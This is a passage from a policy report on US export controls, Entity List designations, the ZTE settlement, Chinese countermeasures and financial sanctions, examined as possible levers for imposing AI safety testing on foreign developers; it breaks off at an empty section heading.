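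A fine is easy to collect when the offender has American assets. In 2023 Seagate, a hard drive maker run from California, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million foreign-made drives covered by the foreign direct product rule. An operator with no American assets could ignore a fine, but would find it harder to replace its supplier.

Malaysia's government also has reasons to help. Stan lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations as penalties that Commerce may use when countries tolerate evasion. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States was its largest foreign investor. The day after the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's trade ministry was having data centres told not to host or serve the seven companies. Malaysia had promised Washington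 nothing comparable about AI safety.

### Licences that carry duties

The government can use licence conditions to tell a company how to behave better, which it cannot do by refusing a licence. It can then withdraw the licence if the company breaks the conditions.

Under the January rule on H200-class chips, an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter says. A seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. The text in the Federal Register also requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes an earlier scheme that lets foreign data centres get advance approval for many shipments if they meet standards for physical security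 and cybersecurity.

Microsoft's deal with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, did more to change a foreign company's behavior. American officials distrusted G42 because of its links to China. Before the deal, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems and said it had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and gave it access to Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, that set duties on security, customer screening and responsible use of AI.

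Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. Courts that would not collect a foreign state's fine will usually enforce an arbitration award under a 1958 convention, which covers more than 170 countries, including the United Arab Emirates. A government that writes safety duties into a commercial contract can therefore make a penalty enforceable in countries whose courts would not collect its fines.

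Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, into the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. It said the Trump administration had since licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, which is roughly 19,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). Later that month the Commerce Department approved direct sales to G42, with security and reporting requirements.

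The G42 case is the best evidence so far that control over chips can change how a foreign AI company behaves, not just what it can buy. G42 gave up suppliers and investments it had freely chosen. But these concessions concerned China and are easy to see. The assurance agreement is not fully public, so outsiders cannot tell how well G42 has met its duties on responsible use. G42 has published a frontier safety framework, as it promised in Seoul, but there is no public evidence that its chip licences depended on this.

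### A safety test as a licence condition

Suppose the US Commerce Department licensed chips for a data centre in Johor with a condition on how customers use them. Customers could use the chips for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP only if an approved laboratory tested, before release, whether the finished model could help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

American law probably allows this. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government restrict exports to protect national security, further foreign policy or fulfil the country's "declared international obligations", and BIS routinely attaches conditions to licences. Dangerous biological and cyber capabilities are easy to present as security risks, but a condition about political bias in a chatbot would be much harder to defend. An evaluation agreement with other states would strengthen the case, since the condition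 would then carry out an international obligation. The act also exempts most BIS actions under it from the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court, so a company would have few ways to fight the condition.

The Biden administration tried a more ambitious approach in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It placed export controls on the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the threshold was 10²⁶ operations and that a new foreign direct product rule would have covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A model trained in Paris by a French company could have become subject to US law because of the chips used to train it. The Trump administration never enforced the framework, and the November rule formally removed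 most of it, including the control on weights, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for the chips themselves.

To impose a condition on chips, Commerce would have to bind the exporter and the data centre, and the data centre would write the duty into its contract with the developer. The data centre's operator could enforce much of it without looking at anyone's code. At 40% efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, and no operator would overlook a bill of that size. But a developer could split the run among operators who do not share records, or use the hours for many small experiments that add up to the same total, so someone would have to combine the operators' figures.

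Timing is a harder problem, because once training ends, the developer can copy the weights to a server in another country and release the model from there. The operator can cut off service but cannot stop the release. A condition would work better if the developer had to pass interim tests during training, while it still needed the chips, or if it still needed the same operator afterwards to serve its customers.

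The test needs a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one. The January laboratory test is manageable because a chip's speed is a number, whereas the result of a model evaluation can shift with the prompts. Commerce could start by requiring only that developers take the test and disclose the result to regulators. Compliance would at least be easy to check, and the results would give officials data for setting a standard later.

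Chinese developers would also have to trust the laboratory. The obvious American choice, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the department that decides which Chinese companies to blacklist. Moonshot or DeepSeek might accept a laboratory in Singapore, but Beijing's draft export catalogue would give the Chinese government a say over whether they could install a restricted model on a foreign server.

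The largest obstacle is Washington's own aim, since the November rule's stated purpose is to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training them, a Chinese company has nothing to gain from passing a safety test. A condition can improve conduct only if the government is prepared to approve those who meet it. Such a condition is therefore more plausible for companies in the Emirates, Malaysia or Brazil than for those in China, at least under current policy. BIS will judge applications for the five added countries case by case, partly on how well each government cooperates. It could add participation in an evaluation agreement to those criteria without a new statute.

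### As substitutes for American chips improve

A developer will accept a condition on using American chips if the chips save it more than meeting the condition costs. Suppose it needs the computing power of 10,000 H100s for a year, and each H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour on American chips or $3 on less efficient Chinese ones. American chips save it about $88 million. If testing and the resulting delay cost $35 million, it will take the test. If Chinese chips improve until the difference is 20 cents an hour, the saving falls to about $18 million, and the developer will buy Chinese chips and skip the test.

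The controls push prices in that direction. Chinese companies that cannot get H200s buy from Huawei instead, and their engineers learn to write software for its chips. Beijing adds to this demand by discouraging purchases of American chips even when Washington allows them. The controls also give foreign toolmakers an incentive to design American parts out of their machines. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because the chips' makers had probably used American technology. The warning may deter a bank in Frankfurt, but it has had little visible effect on users in China, who have no American business to protect.

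The substitutes are not good enough yet. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China, and if McGuire's projection is right, Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in total output even as its individual chips improve. Chinese companies would probably not rent a quarter of their computing power abroad if they had enough at home. American influence over chips should therefore last for some years, and longer for large-scale training than for running finished models, which is easier on weaker hardware.

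Trade negotiations could end it sooner. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January, and China dominates the supply of rare earths that American industry needs. The administration has already reversed itself on the H20. A data-centre owner in Johor who expects another reversal has a reason to keep a Chinese customer until the February deadline, and would have the same reason to delay complying with a safety condition.

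## Entity lists, the ZTE settlement and China's countermeasures

Chip controls depend mainly on what a seller ships and where it goes. The US Commerce Department can also cut off a single foreign company, whatever it wants to buy, by adding it to the Entity List. In 2018 the department used a similar supply ban to make ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the US government. It has never imposed comparable terms on a Chinese AI developer, and since October 2025 China has had a strong means of deterring it from doing so.

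### Getting onto the Entity List and off it

A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, controls the Entity List. The rule that added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025) describes the procedure. To add a company, the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee adds companies by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote, so any department on it can keep a company on the list. Commerce does not have to warn a company or consult the public before adding it.

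A supplier must then get a licence for any deal in which the listed company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. For Zhipu, the requirement covers every item subject to US export law, and officials presume that applications should be refused. A dealer in Hamburg would need a licence to send Zhipu an American-made desk lamp. The list does not stop anyone from buying from a listed company, so a programmer in Ohio can still pay Zhipu to use its models. It also does not freeze the company's money, as financial sanctions can.

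A company that wants to be removed from the list writes to the committee. Commerce estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare, but it does not publish a test for removal. The decision can depend as much on diplomacy as on the company's conduct. In the rule that added Zhipu, the committee also removed three Indian nuclear and mining organisations, partly to support energy cooperation with India.

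### What listing did to Zhipu

Commerce added the Chinese AI developers SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek to the list in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. It listed Zhipu and nine related companies in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI research. According to BusinessWorld, the same round included Sophgo, whose TSMC-made chip was found in a Huawei processor. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* called Zhipu the first Chinese language-model company on the list, although iFlytek and SenseTime also make such models.

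Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. Bloomberg (2025) pointed out that earlier bans on Nvidia's best chips had already limited Zhipu's hardware. Zhipu's later record mostly supports its prediction that the effect on its business would be small. It released the weights of a strong model, GLM-4.5, in July 2025, raised about $560 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and released the larger GLM-5 that February.

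The published figures for GLM-5 suggest why the listing did not stop it. The model uses 40 billion parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the main training run took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly 5 million H100-hours at 40% efficiency, or 100 days on 2,000 H100s. A company can get that much computing power from chips it already owns, rented machines or Chinese substitutes. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model that it said was trained entirely on Huawei chips.

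Zhipu was short of computing power, and in early 2026 it rationed new subscriptions to its coding service. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are not on the list, face the same national chip controls and also complain of shortages. The comparison is rough because the three companies differ in money and talent, but it suggests that listing adds little to the restrictions on a developer in a country that already cannot legally buy the best chips.

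Zhipu's addition to the Entity List had no connection with AI safety. The company is among the Seoul signatories missing from METR's list of published safety frameworks, but publishing one would not have prevented the Entity List designation and would not reverse it now.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, a subsidiary with its own name could usually keep buying American goods after Commerce had listed its parent. Listed companies could also set up new subsidiaries faster than Commerce could list them. On 30 September, Commerce published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies.

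Suppose Orchid and Peony are both on the list. Orchid owns 60% of Quill, a holding company. Quill owns 30% of Reed, an AI developer in Singapore, and Peony owns another 20% of Reed.

1. Orchid owns more than half of Quill, so the restrictions cover Quill.
2. Quill now counts as if Commerce had listed it, so its whole 30% stake in Reed counts. A supplier does not multiply 60% by 30% to get 18%.
3. Adding Peony's 20% gives 50%, so the restrictions cover Reed as well.

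If Peony sold one percentage point of its stake in Reed, the restriction would no longer apply to Reed automatically. Reed's suppliers would still have to treat the large minority stakes as a warning sign and investigate them. A supplier that could not find out who owned Reed would need a licence or a satisfactory explanation before shipping.

The rule had an effect in Europe almost at once. Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owned all of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. On the day Commerce published the rule, the Dutch government issued an order that let it block Nexperia's major decisions. It cited bad management and denied acting under American pressure, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. On 4 October China stopped exports from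 Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, and within weeks Honda was cutting production in North America. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

By then Washington had suspended the Affiliates Rule too. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025) reported that, after trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, Commerce halted the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. It had applied for about six weeks. On the same day Commerce removed the Chinese subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, from the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027. Reed could therefore buy American goods today, subject to the ordinary chip controls, even though the definition that covers it is unchanged.

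### How Commerce put monitors inside ZTE

ZTE, based in Shenzhen, made phones and network equipment and employed about 75,000 people. Between 2010 and 2016 it built American components into equipment for Iran, in breach of the American embargo, and it also shipped goods to North Korea. In March 2016 the US Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List and published internal documents in which its managers planned the evasion. The department then issued successive temporary licences that let American suppliers keep selling to ZTE while it cooperated.

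In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty in a federal court in Texas and accepted $1.19 billion in penalties, of which the Commerce Department suspended $300 million. Commerce took ZTE off the Entity List but could impose a seven-year supply ban if the company broke the agreement. ZTE had also promised to dismiss four senior employees and to discipline 35 others by cutting their bonuses or reprimanding them.

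ZTE dismissed the four but paid nearly all of the others their full bonuses, while telling Commerce in two letters that it had disciplined them. Commerce asked for proof in early 2018, and ZTE admitted in March that the letters were false. On 15 April Commerce activated the ban, which forbade anyone to supply ZTE with items subject to US export law.

ZTE bought phone chips from Qualcomm and optical parts from several smaller American companies, and it relied on Google for its phones' apps. It could not quickly replace any of them. On 9 May it told investors that its main operating activities had ceased. Four days later Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi were working together to get ZTE back into business fast, because China was losing too many jobs.

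The settlement that Commerce announced on 7 June went much further than the one ZTE had broken:

- ZTE paid a fine of $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, to be forfeited if it broke the terms.
- It replaced its entire board and senior leadership within 30 days.
- It agreed to pay for a team of compliance coordinators whom Commerce would choose. They would work inside the company for ten years and report to Commerce as well as to ZTE.
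- Commerce held a new ten-year supply ban in reserve.

The fine and the escrow together came to about twice ZTE's 2017 profit. All ZTE's directors resigned on 29 June, and Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, after the company had deposited the escrow money. In August, Commerce appointed Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, to lead the coordinators. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but congressional negotiators dropped the provision. ZTE's revenue fell 21% in 2018, and the company returned to profit the next year.

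ZTE is the nearest precedent for using a supply ban to impose positive duties on a foreign technology company. Commerce changed who ran ZTE and placed coordinators of its own choosing inside the company, without sending officials to seize anything in Shenzhen. But most of the positive duties concerned compliance with American export law, and none required ZTE to make a safer product. The coordinators could check shipments and customer records against existing rules, whereas an AI evaluator would have no agreed pass mark.

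#### What made the settlement possible

ZTE depended so heavily on American parts that it stopped operating within weeks of losing access to them. An AI developer is harder to stop this way because its installed chips keep running.

Commerce also had a confession and a signed agreement from ZTE. ZTE had accepted in 2017 that breaking its promises could activate the ban, so it had little room to dispute the penalty a year later. The broken promise was easy to establish from payroll records. Commerce could act quickly because the duty was specific, which supports those who stress rule content.

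Beijing's position also mattered, because Xi wanted ZTE to survive and had few ready ways to retaliate against the United States beyond tariffs and delays to American companies' mergers. China has since passed laws that would make such a settlement much harder to accept. An October 2018 law forbids companies in China from helping foreign criminal investigations without official approval, and the 2021 Data Security Law forbids them from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without it. Unless Beijing approved, a Chinese company that accepted American monitors today might be unable to obey both countries' laws.

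The settlement also somewhat weakened Commerce's credibility. Trump treated the ban as something he could trade, so other companies could conclude that appealing to Beijing might get a penalty reduced. Still, ZTE paid a great deal for its reprieve, and the new terms were stricter than the old ones. If Commerce caught a Chinese AI developer buying smuggled chips, it could offer a similar settlement that included independent testing before each release. The developer would accept only if it needed American supplies as badly as ZTE did, and few Chinese developers have let themselves become that dependent since.

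### Beijing's lists and the rare-earth rules

China announced its own blacklist, the unreliable entity list, in May 2019, two weeks after Washington listed Huawei, and issued detailed rules in 2020. The Commerce Ministry can list a foreign company for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or for discriminating against Chinese companies. The ministry can then bar the company from trading with China or making new investments there, fine it, and keep its staff out of the country.

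In October 2025 China's commerce ministry added TechInsights to its unreliable entity list and barred people and organisations in China from giving it data. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, had detected a breach of American rules when it found a chip made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI processor. A laboratory that tested Chinese models for an international body could face the same treatment if Beijing disliked its findings.

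China has a separate export control list for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, BYD and others to its list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). Two weeks later China barred dual-use exports to ten American organisations, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese minerals. The ban also forbids people and organisations in any country from passing Chinese-origin dual-use items to the ten, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). A trader in Rotterdam who did so would break Chinese law, just as the dealer in Hamburg would break American law by sending Zhipu the lamp.

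China's most powerful measure concerns rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, and the following month a magnet shortage shut a Ford plant in Chicago for a week.

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Beijing announced much broader controls. They included a Chinese version of the foreign direct product rule, which covered certain magnets and other rare-earth products made abroad if Chinese rare-earth materials accounted for at least 0.1% of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The American *de minimis* threshold is normally 25%. If a Japanese factory used $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium in a $200 magnet and sold it to a Dutch builder of chipmaking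 machines, the Chinese share would be 0.5% and the sale would need a licence from Beijing.

Beijing also said it would decide case by case on licences for work on advanced chips and on AI with potential military uses. It would normally refuse buyers on its control lists and companies at least half owned by those buyers, much as the Affiliates Rule did. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them in November, so nobody knows how well it could have enforced them. Chinese customs officers cannot inspect a shipment from Osaka to Eindhoven, but they could refuse the Japanese factory its next delivery of dysprosium, which it could buy from few other suppliers.

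| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | On hold through 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | On hold through 10 January 2027 |
| China's trade and investment bans on 11 American companies | On hold for two months from 10 November |
| China's dual-use export bans on 16 American companies | On hold for two months from 10 November |
| China's ban on exporting certain critical minerals to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
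| China's licences for seven rare earths | In force |

The six notices in the October package also cover some battery materials and very hard industrial materials, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that the older licensing system never stopped. Beijing can therefore slow dysprosium deliveries now without ending the truce.

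The relief for named companies is also partial. Chinese businesses must still apply before trading with the 11 American companies, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) explains, and exporters need licences to send dual-use items to the other 16. Beijing can refuse either kind of application.

### Retaliation or legal scope?

Washington and Beijing extended the main suspensions on the same day, 9 November 2026. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) described this as formalising an extension of the trade truce. The Commerce Department gave up the Affiliates Rule, a tool it had the authority to use, while China gave up a larger one. The department had not found a legal flaw in the rule, and no court had struck it down.

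The handling of DeepSeek provides more direct evidence. In June, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but that Commerce had not published their names. At least 75 of those awaiting publication were Chinese businesses in chipmaking, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. BIS did not explain the delay.

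If the report is right, officials had the legal power, the votes and the evidence they thought they needed, and only publication remained. The timing fits too. Caixin records that Washington listed 54 Chinese companies in March 2025 and more than 20 in September. After October it made no additions for over a year, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The statute and the committee had not changed, but China had shown that it could stop American factories.

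In the formula for compliance, fear of retaliation lowers *q*, the chance that a government acts. Let *B* be the value officials place on punishing a company, *r* the chance that China retaliates, and *L* the harm retaliation would do. Officials act only if *B* > *r* × *L*. If they value listing DeepSeek at $500 million and see a 10% chance of a magnet embargo that would cost American industry $20 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion, so they leave DeepSeek off the list. More magnet factories outside China would change this calculation a good deal by reducing *L*, while a wider ownership rule would barely affect it.

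Officials may have had reasons other than fear for not listing DeepSeek. The administration wanted a trade deal for its own sake, and Reuters reported that the bureau was having broader difficulty issuing new rules. Judging from Zhipu's case, listing DeepSeek would also have achieved little, so officials may have thought waiting would do little harm. The DeepSeek case is therefore weaker evidence about tools that would hurt a Chinese developer more.

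Washington also kept acting during the truce. The Pentagon published its list of military companies in June. In November, Commerce restricted rented computing power, which probably affects Chinese developers more than being listed does. Later that month, the department listed Megaspeed and its affiliates, its first listings since October 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had publicly complained about the delay. All seven listed companies have addresses in South-East Asia, though ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one as a subsidiary of Alibaba.

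China responded mildly to the Megaspeed listing. The next day, it extended its suspension of the critical-minerals ban to 27 January, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). Perhaps Beijing is waiting until January to respond more strongly, or perhaps American officials had overestimated the danger. In June, China had cut off ten American organisations in response to a mere list of names, so neither government can easily predict which step the other will punish.

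Retaliation therefore limits the Entity List more than legal scope does, at least for well-known companies in China, but it does not stop every American measure. A safety agreement could reduce the problem if China accepted in advance specific penalties for specific breaches. World Trade Organization rules work roughly this way, allowing a country that wins a dispute to impose trade penalties up to a level that arbitrators set. Without such consent, Beijing would probably treat the listing of a Chinese laboratory for skipping a test as part of the trade war.

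The truce is due to end on 10 January. If it lapses and Commerce publishes the DeepSeek listing within weeks, fear of upsetting the truce probably caused the delay. If Commerce still doesn't publish the listing, the bureau's own weakness or a lack of interest is the more likely explanation.

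## Dollar clearing and the threat of exclusion from American banks

The Entity List restricts what a company can buy but does not block its payments. The US Treasury can do that by ordering American banks to refuse them. This can hurt even a foreign company that buys nothing American, because banks settle most cross-border dollar payments through accounts in the United States, a process known as dollar clearing. By early December 2026, the Treasury had apparently not used its strongest financial sanctions against any frontier developer.

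### A payment from Azerbaijan to Belarus

Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, economists at the New York Federal Reserve, point out that customs officers can stop goods at a border, but money moves through networks of banks. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a Belarusian fertilizer producer that invoices a customer in Azerbaijan in dollars, say for $200,000.

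1. The customer tells its bank in Azerbaijan to pay. The bank debits the customer and sends an instruction to JPMorgan Chase, where it keeps a dollar account of its own.
2. JPMorgan takes $200,000 out of the Azerbaijani bank's account.
3. JPMorgan pays Citibank, where the producer's bank keeps its dollars. Both American banks have accounts at the Federal Reserve, so the money moves from one of those accounts to the other.
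4. Citibank credits the Belarusian bank, which pays the producer.

JPMorgan and Citibank are acting here as correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them. Large payments between correspondents go through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, a private clearing system. The South China Morning Post's *How the US uses the dollar payments system to impose sanctions* gives an older count of 47 CHIPS members, including the Bank of China and the Bank of Communications. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries messages between banks and holds no money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues*.

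Neither the buyer nor the seller is American, and the fertilizer never enters the United States. American law applies because JPMorgan and Citibank handle the payment there. If the Treasury has sanctioned the producer, the banks must stop the payment. They find such payments with software that searches payment messages for listed names and embargoed countries.

The two foreign companies can also be liable, because the emergency-powers statute behind most sanctions makes it unlawful to "cause a violation". CSE TransTel, an engineering company in Singapore, sent 104 dollar transfers worth just over $11 million in connection with business in Iran. Its Singaporean bank used American banks, so the money passed through the United States. TransTel paid $12 million to settle, according to the *Settlement Agreement* (2017) with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions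 agency. *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction*, by the law firm Akin Gump, pointed out that the case involved no American people or goods. Because TransTel settled, no judge ruled on whether such a thin link to the United States was enough to make it liable.

### Three kinds of financial sanction

| Measure | Who has to comply | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking sanctions | Americans, American banks, and foreigners whose payments pass through those banks | Nearly all dealings with the target, whose American assets the Treasury freezes |
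| Secondary sanctions | Foreign banks and companies that want to keep their own access to the United States | Dealings with the target even where nothing American is involved |
| Investment ban | American investors | Buying the target's shares or bonds, while trade and payments continue |

Secondary sanctions extend furthest. A Turkish bank that pays a blocked company in lira, inside Turkey, breaks no American law that binds it, but the Treasury can punish it by closing its accounts in New York. The threat works only if the bank needs those accounts.

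### BNP Paribas

Between 2004 and 2012 the French bank BNP Paribas moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. Its employees knew about the embargo. The *USA v BNP Paribas Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, describes payment messages that staff had stamped "ATTENTION: US EMBARGO" and quotes an internal policy, in use until 2004, of never naming Sudanese entities in messages to American banks. Without those names, the payments passed through the filters in New York.

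In June 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion. New York's financial regulator also required 13 employees to leave, including the chief operating officer, and stopped parts of the bank from clearing dollars directly for a year. The bank's announcement said this suspension mainly affected its oil, gas and commodity finance. The bank also could not clear dollars for outside banks in New York and London for two years, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches*. The NZ Herald reported that the regulator imposed the suspension instead of revoking the bank's New York licence. President Hollande had appealed to President Obama, who declined to intervene. BNP's profit fell from €4.8 billion in 2013 to €157 million in 2014.

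A foreign bank paid this much because losing its American business would have cost it more. But the United States had the same power over BNP in 2004, the Sudan embargo had been clear since 1997, and the bank's own lawyers had told it that the business was illegal. Detection, the *p* in the earlier formula, was missing for most of a decade, and the threat of an enormous penalty had little effect on people who did not expect to be caught.

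### European companies in Iran

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and began restoring secondary sanctions. The European Union responded by updating its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. European companies trading with Iran then faced contradictory rules.

When American and EU rules on Iran conflicted, most European companies followed the American ones. The French oil company Total gave up a $4.8 billion gas project in Iran. It explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, that Americans owned over 30% of its shares, and that it had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

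In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX to give companies a way round the banks. It would match trades so that no money had to cross Iran's border. For example, a German company selling medicine to Tehran would collect its euros from an Italian importer of Iranian pistachios, and inside Iran the buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower. INSTEX completed one transaction, a medical shipment in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. It struggled partly because companies feared American sanctions, and partly because Iran's oil exports to Europe had stopped, which left little Iranian trade to match against European sales.

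Both rules were clear and in force, so differences in drafting cannot explain which one companies obeyed. European governments rarely tried to punish anyone under the blocking statute, and any fine would have been small compared with the loss of dollar financing.

Iran's government yielded much less than the companies did. It began exceeding the agreement's limits on uranium enrichment in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by 2021. Iranian money also still moves through the dollar system. Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks* reports a Treasury finding that an Emirati branch of Egypt's Banque Misr had handled $1.8 billion for Iranian shadow networks.

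### Chinese banks and Russian payments

Large Chinese banks also need dollars. On 22 December 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that let the Treasury cut off from American banks any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In February 2024 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Russian importers used, had stopped serving them. Other banks delayed or returned payments. China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16% lower than a year earlier.

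Many of these payments were in yuan and did not need to pass through New York. The banks were protecting the dollar accounts they used for all their other customers. The Treasury got this result without sanctioning any Chinese bank under the order that year.

Traders adapted within months. They moved their business to small regional banks that had little American business to lose, or hired payment agents in third countries. Over the whole of 2024, China's exports to Russia rose about 4%, to a record. The threat made the trade slower and more expensive, and probably stopped some military goods, but it did not reduce total trade for long.

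Beijing has since made obeying Washington riskier for Chinese banks. In April 2026 the United States sanctioned a fifth independent Chinese refinery over Iranian oil, and OFAC warned banks about all five. On 2 May the Commerce Ministry ordered people and companies in China not to comply with the sanctions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). A bank that has one of these refineries as a customer must now go against either the American or the Chinese government.

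### What the Treasury has done to AI companies

The best-known case is the investment ban on SenseTime, a company then known mainly for facial recognition. On 10 December 2021, as SenseTime was about to price its first public share sale in Hong Kong, the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, saying the company's software could pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. SenseTime denied the accusation and postponed the sale. It then excluded American investors, brought in more Chinese state-backed money, and listed on 30 December. It raised about $740 million, compared with an original maximum of about $767 million.

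The ban delayed SenseTime by three weeks and drove away some investors. Its revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, though lower spending on surveillance by Chinese cities probably explains more of that drop than the ban does. In 2024 it sold new shares twice, raising HK$2 billion and HK$2.8 billion. There is no evidence that it changed its products to get off the list.

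Blocking sanctions came closer to the AI industry on 19 October 2026, when the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the Beijing start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material about Google's AI systems while setting up Zhisuan, his own company. MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

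The government acted under a 2023 statute on stolen trade secrets, which lets it choose from a list of penalties. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) records a freeze on all property of MiraclePlus's two funds, with separate bans on payments and currency trades under American jurisdiction, on larger loans from American banks, and on significant American investment. A temporary licence lets companies finish certain dealings by 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

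The sanctions were much harsher than Ding's own punishment. A jury convicted Ding in January, but a judge threw out the economic espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. The Justice Department is appealing. Officials can sanction a company based solely on their own finding that it knowingly took part in a significant theft or benefited from one.

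Zhisuan is a start-up and MiraclePlus an investor, so neither is a frontier developer. Sberbank, the Russian bank that develops the GigaChat models, is not one either, and the Treasury blocked it in April 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Moonshot is the most likely to be the first frontier developer blocked. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a senior White House official accused Moonshot in July of secretly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on even the Entity List over distillation.

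### What a blocked developer would lose and keep

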